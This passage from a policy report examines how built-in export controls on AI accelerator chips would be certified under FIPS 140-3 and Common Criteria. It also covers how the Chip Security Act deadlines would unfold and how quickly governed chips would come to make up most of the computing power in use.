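The best precedent therefore depends on the stage. Caliptra and the H100 are the closest guides to how long a new circuit takes to reach the market and work properly. The emergency-call rule is the best guide to how quickly lawful owners adopt a control once the law requires it, although data centres may buy new accelerators at a different rate than people buy new phones. The only control that faced hostile owners from the start lasted less than a year, so none of these cases supports a forecast that a control will keep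 working against such owners for the years it takes to spread.

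## How long does certification take, and who would do it?

Certifying a built-in control would probably take one to two years after a laboratory receives it, but much of that time can overlap with the chip's design and production. Certification need not delay exports if all goes well, but could delay them by about two years if testers find a fault in the circuits. No scheme today certifies an export-control function on an AI chip, so someone would first have to write the standard and decide who tests against it.

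### What a certificate would have to show

A certifier would need to know that the control works. In a location check, the chip must sign replies only with its own key, the landmarks must never place a distant chip closer than it is, and compliant chips must rarely fail. An operating licence must let the chip run until its allowance runs out and then stop it.

The control also has to resist a specified kind of attacker. A laboratory can estimate what an attack would cost, but it can't test whether a chip is "secure" in general. Petrie's limit of $100,000 per chip gives testers a usable threshold, since a chip fails if they can find a way to unlock it for less.

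Finally, the control must not create a new security weakness. A hacker could use code that halts chips to shut down a data centre, and anyone who stole the licence issuer's signing key could unlock smuggled chips. Lawful customers would have good reason to resist a control that nobody had tested for such problems.

Nvidia's H100 already has a certificate that covers part of what built-in export controls would need. According to Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the chip completed validation at Level 2 of four under FIPS 140-3, the US federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the part of a product that stores keys, encrypts data or signs messages. Level 2 requires the module to use approved cryptography and to show some evidence if someone tampers with it. The certificate does not show that an H100 can prove its location or that it would stop working without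 a licence. A future certifier could still reuse some of the results, because location checks and licensing both depend on cryptographic signatures.

### How FIPS 140-3 validation works

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, runs the validation programme for cryptographic modules with Canada's cyber security agency. Independent accredited laboratories test each module and the government reviews their reports, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. US federal agencies must treat data as unprotected if the cryptography used to protect it has not been validated.

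NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps:

1. The company hires a laboratory and gives it the module and its documents. The laboratory runs a published set of tests.
2. The laboratory sends its report to NIST with a signed letter that recommends validation. NIST collects a fee.
3. NIST makes a quick check of the report. If it has comments, the laboratory answers them and resubmits.
4. The module waits for a reviewer. Reviewers then read the documents and send the laboratory a combined set of comments.
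5. The laboratory responds, with more tests if necessary. This step can go back and forth several times.
6. NIST and the laboratory make a final check, and NIST issues the certificate.

Some components need their own certificates before the laboratory can submit its report. Geomys, which maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, had finished all its algorithm and functional tests for one module but was still waiting for a certificate for the module's source of random numbers.

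### How long validation takes now

Older accounts describe long delays. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the whole certification process at 18 to 30 months and more than $200,000, with a wait of nearly two years before NIST's review begins. NIST opened FIPS 140-3 to submissions in September 2020, but only 19 modules had completed validation by early 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. A new scheme for export controls could start just as slowly.

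The queue has since become much shorter. It held 281 modules on 9 February 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a dated copy of NIST's list. The number had fallen to 244 by 24 July, according to a later sec-certs copy, and to 181 by 30 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026).

NIST shows details for 172 of those 181 modules. Of these, reviewers were working on 69, 71 were going through comments, and only 13 were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of those 13 had reached that stage since late October.

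The certificate numbers give a rough idea of the current wait. NIST issued number 5445 on 28 July and number 5597 on 19 November, according to two versions of atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a testing laboratory's list of certificates. If NIST issues the numbers in order, then

```
certificates issued = 5597 - 5445 = 152 in 114 days, or about 40 a month
expected wait       = 181 modules / 40 a month = about 4.5 months
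```

This assumes that NIST keeps up the same pace and takes modules roughly in turn. Individual modules can take much longer:

| Module | Wait for a reviewer | Review and comments | Total in NIST's queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro card, from May 2025 | 329 days | 48 days | 377 days |
| Intel network controller, from June 2025 | 250 days | 91 days | 341 days |
| Nvidia Vera PSC, from August 2026 | 26 days | At least 51 days | At least 77 days |

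The figures come from sec-certs' pages on the AWS, Intel and Nvidia modules. The Nvidia module apparently belongs to the CPU in Vera Rubin. It was still under review on 6 November but was no longer among the displayed modules on 30 November, so NIST may have certified it by then or may not be displaying it.

Now that modules seldom wait long for a reviewer, the laboratory stage matters more. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* lists a module from the software company SafeLogic as being at its laboratory on 30 October 2025. The laboratory finished in about six and a half months. In *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, Archer (2026) expected a certificate before the end of the year, but on 30 November 2026 NIST was still considering the laboratory's answers to its comments. By then the process had taken 13 months, although the product had no chip to test.

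The H100 took far longer. Another sec-certs copy of the list dates its laboratory listing to 22 February 2024. Its certificate number, 5446, comes just after the one NIST issued on 28 July 2026, so the process took about 29 months. The same copy contains an entry from mid-July 2025, so the H100 was still at the laboratory nearly 17 months after it was listed. Nvidia received the certificate nearly four years after the first H100s shipped. However, Nvidia had no export rule to meet, and the list doesn't show how much of the delay was due to the laboratory.

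Testing laboratories are already busy. NIST's *IUT List* (2026) had 226 modules under test on 28 November, about 30 of them listed since 2024. NIST's *NVLAP Lab Bulletin LB-163-2026* (2026) announced in March that the agency was pausing applications from new testing laboratories because it lacked the staff to assess them promptly. It set no date for reopening. A government that wanted accelerators to go through this system would probably have to pay for more reviewers and laboratories first.

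On current evidence, 12 to 24 months is a reasonable planning range for certifying a new hardware module, including time at both the laboratory and NIST. An accelerator can take longer, as the H100 did.

### Common Criteria and secure chips

Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of many kinds of products, including the chips in bank cards and passports. It is closer to what an export control needs, because evaluators can test any security function the company describes, and they try to break it.

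The company starts by writing a security target, a document that sets out what the product protects, which attackers it should resist and which functions provide that protection. Companies often base it on a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. A licensed laboratory then studies the design, visits development and production sites, runs functional tests and attacks the chip. A national authority, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

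Evaluation assurance levels run from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means evaluators examined the design more thoroughly, but the product isn't necessarily more secure. Secure chips commonly have certificates at EAL5 or EAL6, with an added requirement to resist highly capable attackers. Laboratories rate an attack by the time, skill, equipment, inside knowledge and number of sample chips it needs. Such a rating would suit export controls well, because an attack that ruins hundreds of chips is much less useful to a smuggler than one that works every time.

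There is no public queue like NIST's, so durations are harder to check. As a rule of thumb, a mid-level evaluation takes 6 to 12 months, and evaluating a new high-assurance chip takes 12 to 24 months. Evaluation can be faster for a variant of a chip that the same laboratory has already evaluated.

Common Criteria has no protection profile for an export control on an accelerator. A government could commission one, but chip companies, laboratories and several authorities would want to comment on it, which could easily take a year. Accelerators are far larger than the chips in bank cards, so evaluators would probably have to confine the certificate to a small security block and then check separately that the rest of the accelerator can't run without it. A US regulator might also hesitate to rely on foreign authorities.

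### What happens when the firmware changes

A certificate covers particular versions of a product's hardware and firmware. For example, a NIST (2025) list of certificates gives both the hardware and firmware versions of a security module from the company Privoro. Amazon has several entries in NIST's lists for a single security device because it submits different combinations of hardware and firmware separately.

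NIST has shorter procedures for minor firmware changes and for fixes to known vulnerabilities, but larger changes need more testing. Under Common Criteria, the company analyses the effect of a change, and the authority decides whether to extend the certificate or require another evaluation. In both schemes, the new version is uncertified until the authority accepts it.

Companies that update often can therefore find that their latest version is never certified. On 30 November 2026, NIST was still processing four Apple modules for version 26 of Apple's operating systems, although laboratories had started work on version 27 in October. If an accelerator maker released new firmware every three months and each version took four and a half months to certify, every certificate would arrive six weeks after a newer version had replaced the one it covers.

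Certification is awkward for built-in controls because attackers will look for flaws in them, which the maker will need to fix quickly. If the law accepted only certified firmware, an owner would have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and an uncertified version that fixes it. An owner who installed the fix could not return to the certified version, because rollback protection blocks older firmware.

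A regulator could avoid most of this by certifying the root of trust and the update mechanism once, then letting the maker issue urgent fixes immediately and submit them for review within, say, 90 days. The parts that rarely change would get the slow, thorough evaluation. The regulator would have to trust the maker for up to three months at a time, which seems acceptable because the maker already holds the firmware signing key.

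### The test that Commerce attached to H200 sales

The Commerce Department has already required third-party testing of accelerators, though not to certify built-in export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It allowed case-by-case approval of exports to China and Macau for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, provided a laboratory tested every shipment before it left the United States.

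The laboratory had to confirm four specifications:

- total processing performance, the measure of computing speed in US export rules
- the speed of the connection between the chip and its memory
- the speed of the chip's connections to other devices
- the amount of memory in the chip's package

None of these could be higher than the figure in the exporter's licence application. The laboratory could test a representative sample from each batch, as long as it chose the sample itself. It then gave the exporter a certificate to submit to the Bureau before the chips left.

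The laboratory had to have its headquarters in the United States, could not be controlled by companies from China or other restricted countries, and could earn nothing from the sale except its testing fee. The testing had to take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan had to be sent there before they could go to China. The Bureau could disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason. An exporter using that laboratory would then lose access to case-by-case approval until the exporter named another.

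The Bureau of Industry and Security told the press that the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security". But the rule mentions only technical capabilities and functions, and all the specifications it names are performance limits. So a laboratory could certify an H200 without checking its root of trust, its firmware or whether anyone could track it. Testing a sample of chips also works better for performance than for security, because chips of the same model are much alike. A sample can show that a batch contains a control, but testers would have to try to break the design to learn how well the control resists an attacker.

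The rule set no deadline for the tests, and there is no public figure for how long they took or how much they delayed shipments. Neither can be inferred from the dates of H200 sales, because those sales also depended on licence approvals and later ended. But measuring four specifications on a sample should take days or weeks, so the tests are a poor guide to how long it would take to certify a control.

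The January test is a better guide to who could do the work. The Bureau got testing started without building a laboratory or waiting for an accreditation programme. For built-in controls, NIST could write the requirements, accredited private laboratories could test the design, and the Bureau could decide which certificate each export needs. The January test could become a final check that the chips in a shipment match the certified design. An intelligence agency would probably have to help with any control meant to stop a state, because private laboratories may not know the best attacks.

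### How much can overlap with production?

Testers can start long before the factory makes a chip, but they can't finish:

| Work | Earliest point | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Review the stated attacker and the specification | Before the design freeze | Documents |
| Check the security circuits' code and proofs | Before the design freeze | RTL |
| Test licence counting and rollback protection | Before tape-out | An emulator |
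| Measure the accuracy of location checks | Any time | An older chip with a suitable key |
| Test the random-number generator | First silicon | Packaged chips |
| Attack the chip with voltage faults, probes or ion beams | First silicon | Packaged chips, many of which won't survive |
| Test tamper sensors and the enclosure | Final package | Finished units |
| Check how the factory installs secret keys | Production | The working production line |

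The first two rows are the most valuable because fixing a flaw before the freeze may take a few days of engineering instead of a respin.

Suppose a laboratory receives packaged chips on the same day as the first customers and production starts six months later, about as quickly as with Vera Rubin. If the maker waits for the certificate before exporting, then

```
delay to exports = silicon tests + repairs and retests + final review - 6 months
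```

The durations below are assumptions, informed by the FIPS figures above.

| | Good case | Slow case | Fault in the circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon tests | 3 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Repairs and retests | None | 4 months (firmware) | 18 months (new silicon) |
| Final review | 3 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Total from first samples | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| **Delay to exports** | **None** | **12 months** | **24 months** |

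The good case assumes that reviewers have approved the documents and code in advance, and that the final review is somewhat quicker than the four and a half months NIST currently takes. At NIST's current pace, it would take six weeks longer. The 18 months in the last column consist of three to correct the design, nine to make new chips and six to test them. A company that launches a chip every year might give up on exporting the faulty one and put the correction into a later chip.

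Nvidia's own modules suggest that the overlap is realistic. The H100's laboratory listing dates from more than a year after the chip first shipped, but the Vera module had passed its laboratory tests by 21 August 2026, around the time Vera Rubin's production shipments began. Nvidia evidently started far earlier relative to shipping than it did with the H100, although the Vera module has much less to test than a complete export control would.

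If the rule doesn't cover chips sold inside the United States, certification would delay only exports. The maker could sell chips domestically while it waited, and the factory could keep running. A certificate that came a year late would still hurt the maker, because a chip loses much of its value once its successor is on sale.

### Strict or fast?

The best argument for strict certification is that nobody can patch a fault in a chip's circuits. A weakness in one generation of chips with built-in export controls could affect millions of them for as long as they stay in use, and smugglers would need to find it only once.

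However, even strict certification misses flaws. In October 2017, researchers announced that Infineon security chips, some of them certified under both Common Criteria and the older FIPS 140-2, had been generating keys that attackers could break. The flaw had existed for years, and another six months of document review might not have found it. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on hundreds of thousands of identity cards as a result.

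Delay can do harm too, depending on what the law allows in the meantime. If makers may keep exporting chips without controls until certified ones are ready, each month adds to the stock of chips that nobody can track. If uncertified exports are illegal, delay mostly reduces the makers' sales and may send their customers to foreign rivals.

NIST has already traded some strictness for speed. In June 2024, it began issuing interim certificates for modules that companies had submitted before January 2024. These certificates last two years instead of the usual five. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* attributes the shorter period to a less rigorous review, which provides less assurance. NIST says the interim option has greatly sped up its processing. It also acknowledges that its review has struggled to keep pace with the number of modules, and it is trying to automate parts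 of the process.

An interim certificate would suit firmware controls, which the maker can replace when the certificate expires. It would be riskier for new silicon, because chips already abroad would keep any flaw even if a regulator refused to renew the certificate and stopped further exports.

Red-teaming, in which a government or company invites skilled attackers to break the control, could make a short certification more trustworthy. Petrie recommends it for firmware licences. For silicon, a regulator could give several independent teams the full design and a few hundred sample chips between first silicon and production, and pay them for every successful attack. This is likely to find more practical weaknesses than the same time spent on paperwork. But if the teams fail, that shows only that the control can withstand a few months of effort, and a foreign intelligence service could spend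 years trying to break it.

Approving exports in stages, by destination, would let them begin before the hardest tests finish. A maker could ship first to countries where diversion is rare, using an interim certificate and a location check. Shipments to places where smugglers often buy chips would wait until the physical attack tests were done, and shipments to restricted countries would wait for the full certificate. US export rules already vary by destination, so this would fit the existing system.

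The risk is that smugglers would buy in whichever country got the least secure chips. Regulators would have to rank countries by their record of diversion rather than by how friendly their governments are, and update the ranking as smuggling routes change. They could also limit early shipments to large cloud companies that accept inspections. With those limits, staged approval seems better than holding every export until testers have finished testing the chips against the most capable attacker.

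## When could the law require such chips?

The Chip Security Act would probably require exporters to use some kind of chip security mechanism by late December 2027. It would not require changes to the silicon by then, and might never. The Act would let the Commerce Department require stronger mechanisms after further study, but chips redesigned to meet such a requirement would probably not ship before September 2030. Conditions on export licences could take effect much sooner, but they apply only to sales that need a licence.

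### Where the bill stands

As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but not yet law. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the defence package for fiscal 2027, along with two other bills on chip exports. He was the last lawmaker whose consent the negotiators needed. Congress could publish the final text within days. Both chambers must then pass the package, and the president must sign it.

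The final wording is still uncertain. The Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill on 14 July, and the House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, describes a plan to add the Chip Security Act to the Senate bill through a manager's amendment, a set of changes that the bill's leaders propose together. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were circulating revised texts in November.

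Eastland's sources describe the last round of changes as minimal, so the amendment Huizenga offered in the House on 28 June 2026 is a good guide to the law. However, negotiators may have started from the Senate's wording instead.

Congress could still drop the bill, though that now looks unlikely. In 2025, a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence package. This year's bills are past the stage at which such measures are usually removed. The administration had given lawmakers feedback without endorsing the measures, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, and Trump's veto in December 2020 delayed that year's package by only nine days.

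Washington Examiner's *NDAA text neglects IVF expansion and housing but includes China restrictions* (2025) reports that last year's final text was released on 7 December 2025. Trump signed it on 18 December. At a similar pace, this year's package would become law around 21 December 2026.

### From 180 days to a year

Senator Tom Cotton's original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require location verification on exported chips. ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the clause. A House draft then doubled the deadline, as the visible edits in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) show. Later versions kept the one-year limit but changed what the mechanism has to achieve:

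| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | What the mechanism must do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days | Verify the chip's location |
| July 2025, House draft | One year | Verify location, with audits and company certifications as accepted methods |
| August 2025, House amendment | One year | Permit location verification |
| March 2026, committee version | One year | Show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
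| June 2026, House amendment | One year, after a report and a proposed rule | Show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as this fits Commerce's own recommendations |

The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) published the August wording in an amendment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42 to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

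Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the March version and assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association lengthened the deadlines. Nobody has shown this, but it is plausible because the draft that doubled the deadline dates from July 2025, the month trade groups asked Congress for a full feasibility review.

The change of purpose matters more than the extra six months. The original bill would have made exporters "outfit" every covered chip with a way to verify its location. The July draft instead required them to "secure" the chip, which they could arguably do by having an auditor count chips in a warehouse, without modifying the chips. By March 2026, the mechanism no longer had to verify location if it could reveal diversion another way.

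The June text also ties the requirement to a report that Commerce itself will write. If the report recommends only audits and inventories, the requirement need not include anything more.

### The calendar

If the Act becomes law on 21 December 2026 with the June timetable, the deadlines fall on these dates:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress with recommended mechanisms | 210 days | 19 July 2027 |
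| Proposed rule | 270 days | 17 September 2027 |
| Final rule, with the requirement in force | 1 year | 21 December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | 21 December 2028 |
| Three further assessments | Yearly | December 2029, 2030 and 2031 |
| Power to require stronger mechanisms, after the first assessment | 2 years from the assessment | December 2030 |
| The same power, after the last assessment | 2 years from the assessment | December 2033 |

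Rehman points out that these are maximum times, so Commerce could finish any step early. The original 180 days would have ended on 19 June 2027, a month before the report is now due.

Commerce would have 60 days to turn its report into a proposed rule and another 95 days to finalize it. If it took comments for 60 days, it would have 35 days left to read them, revise the text and consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The amendment also calls for advice on difficult questions, such as how the rule should work in countries whose privacy laws restrict data exports.

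The deadline for the final rule is also the deadline for meeting the requirement, so companies would get no transition period. A chip maker that waited for the proposed rule would have about three months to comply. Even a fast firmware project would take twice that long, so the chip maker would need to start before the report appears or rely on existing audits and software.

The requirement would apply to exports, to re-exports from one foreign country to another, and to transfers within a foreign country. An H100 that a Malaysian company bought in 2024 could therefore fall under the rule if the company resold it in 2028. A company that kept its old chips would have no new duty. The text covers only products meant for data centres and exempts ordinary server processors and most network switches.

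### What the first requirement can demand

The first requirement has to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment", which is the day the president signs the law. Commerce therefore does not have to require a mechanism that only becomes practical in the autumn of 2027. No accelerator with a new export-control circuit exists in December 2026, so Commerce could hardly call one feasible.

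The same clause makes software checks hard for the industry to resist. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds about three weeks before the likely signing date, so it would struggle to argue that tracking was infeasible on that date. The company could still argue that a particular method was inappropriate, for example because it raised too many false alarms.

Huizenga's text accepts four ways to satisfy the requirement:

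- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips
- ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill also calls the company statements attestations, but these come from people and need no cryptography. A US cloud company could sign one for its data centre in Singapore, provided it kept secure control of the chips there during operation, repair and disposal. Commerce can set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could let that cloud company count its own chips but require location checks from a small reseller in the same city.

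The outcome would probably be a mix of ping-based checks where smuggling is common and paperwork elsewhere. Eastland's account of the final package is similar, describing a choice between location tracking and inventory monitoring. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could remove anything incriminating before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, but Commerce could meet it by requiring short-notice visits in the rule.

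Under another clause, nothing in the section directs Commerce to mandate a location mechanism "that requires physical changes to hardware" or features that might hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch. An operating licence would probably count as such a feature.

These limits apply to what Congress orders and don't clearly forbid Commerce from going further. The exemption has also narrowed. The July 2025 draft exempted any "hardware-based" location mechanism, which might have included a ping signed with a key already in the chip. The June 2026 text refers only to physical changes, so new firmware that uses an existing key is plainly not exempt.

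The Act's first stage therefore doesn't require a new generation of chips with export controls built into the silicon. It doesn't necessarily require chips with firmware-based controls either, because audits could cover every exported unit.

### Could the second stage lead to new silicon?

The bill set later deadlines for stronger mechanisms because each new generation of chips takes years to develop, according to a summary from Senator Cotton's office. The 2025 versions required Commerce to mandate any stronger mechanism it judged appropriate. Huizenga's amendment changed "shall" to "may", so Commerce could decide not to require a tamper-evident enclosure, for example, even if it found one feasible, cheap and effective.

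Commerce has to study methods that prevent tampering. It must estimate what each would cost, how much it would slow the chip, whether it would introduce new weaknesses, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. A government estimate of the attacker's costs would be valuable even if no requirement followed, because published estimates are rough.

The two-year window after each assessment is barely long enough to add new circuits to a chip. Suppose Commerce finishes its first assessment on 21 December 2028 and wants exported chips to comply two years later. If a chip's design freezes 18 to 24 months before shipment, designs for chips due to ship in December 2030 would freeze between December 2028 and June 2029. Commerce would have at most six months, and possibly no time, to turn its assessment into a precise technical requirement.

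For a company that launches a chip every September, the dates work out as follows:

```
18-month lead:  freeze in March 2029      -> first compliant chip in September 2030
24-month lead:  freeze in September 2028  -> missed, because the assessment comes later
                freeze in September 2029  -> first compliant chip in September 2031
```

The 18-month case gives engineers less than three months between the assessment and the freeze, so it works only if they start from an early draft, which Commerce could publish. Its July 2027 report must identify directions for further research and include a roadmap, and a chipmaker could treat the report as advance notice. If Commerce also completed the assessment a year early, in December 2027, compliant chips could ship a year sooner.

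Commerce's authority late in the window is less clear. The amendment lets it require stronger mechanisms "not later than two years" after an assessment, which could mean either that Commerce must issue the requirement by then or that exporters must comply by then. If exporters must comply by then, a requirement for new circuits issued in mid-2030 would stop exports of every chip that lacked them, because no maker could redesign a chip in the remaining six months.

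The first assessment is also due a month before the next presidential inauguration, on 20 January 2029. The decision whether to use the power would probably fall to the new administration, which might want to repeat some of the work.

Congress also lets the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting three other departments, waive any requirement that puts an undue burden on US competitiveness, among other conditions. The Secretary must send Congress a detailed quantitative justification at least 30 days beforehand. The July 2025 draft required only seven days' notice, so a waiver has become slower and more visible.

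Incentives could bring redesigned chips sooner than a mandate would. In its reports, Commerce can recommend looser export rules for chips that include the mechanisms, and the July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. A company that expected these changes to increase its sales in the Gulf or Southeast Asia might add the circuits without being ordered to. It would not have to wait for the assessment, though it would want a firm promise before spending money on the design.

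### What an export licence can require now

Commerce can impose controls on a particular sale without the new Act by attaching conditions to the export licence. A seller who breaks those conditions violates export law. Typical conditions limit who may use a product and for what, forbid resale without permission, or require the exporter to keep records and report on deliveries. Conditions could also require the buyer to accept surprise audits, install location software or report any chip that stops responding.

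A licence condition can take effect as soon as the exporter ships. Such conditions work well for software and audits, which need no new chip. A condition that required a new circuit would block the sale until a compliant chip existed.

US regulations give the Commerce Department 90 days from the date it registers an export license application to decide it or refer it to the president. During that period, it consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Time the applicant spends answering questions doesn't count toward the 90 days, so the total can be longer. Applications across all products took a little over five weeks on average in fiscal 2023, but few were as contentious as a large sale of accelerators.

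The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, might lengthen the licensing process for China. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill as introduced would require Commerce to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. The final version may leave few advanced chips eligible for a licence. Eastland reports that it would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips.

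Licence conditions can apply only to sales that need a licence, but Commerce has just extended the licence requirement to more sales. It did so through an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect before the agency takes comments, which came into force on 19 November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists new licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain US-related or approved parties. Exporters everywhere also need a licence to supply a data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

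That limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of frontier AI.

The new list includes several countries in Southeast Asia, where investigators have looked for diverted chips. Commerce could therefore make location checks a condition of many of the riskiest sales during 2027, before the Act's first requirement takes effect. Sales to countries such as Japan or Germany generally need no licence, so buyers there would be unaffected until the Act applied. The Act's main legal effect is to extend the requirement to those exports.

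### What happened with the H200

Nvidia's attempt to sell H200s in China shows how much can happen between a policy decision and a delivery. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the chip. The Commerce Department's rule followed about five weeks later, on 15 January 2026. Besides requiring the laboratory test, it limited China's purchases to half the volume that the seller supplied to US customers and required buyers to show adequate security procedures.

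The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to licensing records that the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on 19 November. Lau and colleagues report that about two dozen companies received approval as buyers or server assemblers. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, together about a quarter of the total. The Pentagon now lists both companies as Chinese military companies.

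None of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, almost four months after the rule took effect. Even with approval, a buyer has to place an order, China's government has to let the chips in, and the exporter has to get them tested. Nvidia later stopped selling H200s in China.

Some chips may have arrived between May and that halt. Eastland reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips in the three months to October, but there is no public count of how many were H200s. The 880,000 approvals don't measure how many chips are in Chinese data centres.

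Commerce could also have used the approvals to test location checks, by requiring every H200 buyer to run tracking software and report the results. That would have given regulators their first evidence of how such checks perform with reluctant owners. The published rule contained no such condition, although individual licences may have included undisclosed terms.

### Will Commerce meet its deadlines?

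There is little direct evidence on timing, because Congress set no deadline for the main chip export rules. Commerce issued the October 2022 and October 2023 rules on its own initiative. It can act very fast when it wants to. In August 2022, it sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales of the A100 and H100 to China, effective immediately. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after Commerce announced it.

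Those cases are better evidence of how quickly Commerce can act than of how it responds to instructions. Two other cases more closely resemble the Chip Security Act.

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 gave chip companies subsidies on condition that they limit their expansion in China, and Commerce had to write rules explaining the limits. It proposed them in March 2023 and finalized them that September, 409 days after the law passed. The same pace would produce a final chip security rule in early February 2028, about six weeks late. However, Commerce took six months to turn the CHIPS proposal into a final rule, and the new Act would allow about three.

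The second case went much worse. In January 2021, an executive order gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules that would make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Commerce published the proposal in January 2024, two and a half years late. The subject was similar, since the rule would have helped the government find out who was using advanced computing power, but an executive order carries less weight than a statute, and the presidency changed hands the day after Trump signed this one. With a comparable delay, even the proposed version of the chip security rule would not come out until about March 2030.

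The CHIPS rule seems the better comparison because Congress is watching this subject closely, Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Nvidia already has software that Commerce could accept as one way to comply. A delay of a few months is still likely, since the administration has not endorsed the bill and the requirement depends on a report that may come late.

Courts probably would not force Commerce to meet a deadline. Huizenga's amendment applies a section of the Export Control Reform Act that shields export rules from most administrative lawsuits. That makes it harder for chip companies to delay a finished rule in court, but it also makes it difficult to sue over a missed deadline. Congress would have to apply pressure through hearings and budgets.

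## How fast would governed chips come to make up most of the computing power in use?

Governed chips would probably make up most of the exported computing power in use about 15 months to two years after the first one ships. That is faster than the US emergency-call rule, which took more than four years to reach most of its target phones, because the computing power sold each year is growing so fast that older accelerators soon become a small part of the total. Worldwide, governed chips might never reach half, because nearly three-quarters of AI computing power goes to the United States, where the Chip Security Act would not apply.

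### The coverage formula

To calculate coverage, let time zero be the day the first governed chip ships, and suppose that:

- makers ship computing power at a rate of S per year at time zero, and this rate grows continuously at rate g
- every chip works for L years and then retires
- a share a of all computing power shipped from time zero onwards is governed

Continuous growth works like interest that compounds at every instant, so if shipments double each year, g is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.693.

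The first step is to add up everything shipped since time zero and keep the governed share:

```
governed = a x S x (e^(gt) - 1) / g
```

The second step is to add up everything still in use after t years. Older chips have retired, so this covers only the last L years of shipments:

```
in use = S x (e^(gt) - e^(g(t-L))) / g
```

Coverage is the first line divided by the second, which removes S and the g underneath. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(gt) then gives the formula:

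```
coverage = a x (1 - e^(-gt)) / (1 - e^(-gL))
```

The term e^(-gt) is the ratio of the shipping rate at time zero to the rate t years later. When growth is fast, this ratio shrinks quickly and coverage gets close to a. The formula works until t equals L, when the last chip from before time zero has retired. After that, coverage stays at a.

Suppose shipments double every year, chips last five years and every new chip is governed:

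```
after 1 year:   (1 - 1/2) / (1 - 1/32) = 52%
after 2 years:  (1 - 1/4) / (1 - 1/32) = 77%
after 3 years:  (1 - 1/8) / (1 - 1/32) = 90%
```

Without growth, makers replace a fifth of the stock each year, so coverage is only 20%, 40% and 60%.

Coverage cannot exceed a, the share of new computing power that is governed, so if a is below 50%, coverage never reaches half. If a is 60%, the three results with yearly doubling fall to 31%, 46% and 54%, and coverage takes almost two and a half years to reach half, instead of just under one year.

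A production ramp delays coverage. Suppose the governed share of new shipments rises evenly from zero to 100% over the first year, because the factory needs time to switch over. With yearly doubling, coverage is 29% after one year, 66% after two and 85% after three. From the end of the first year, coverage is the same as if all new shipments had become governed at once, a little over six months late.

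### Current growth

Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators each large maker has sold and measures their computing power in H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Sales*, a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed for 8-bit calculations divided by that of an H100. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

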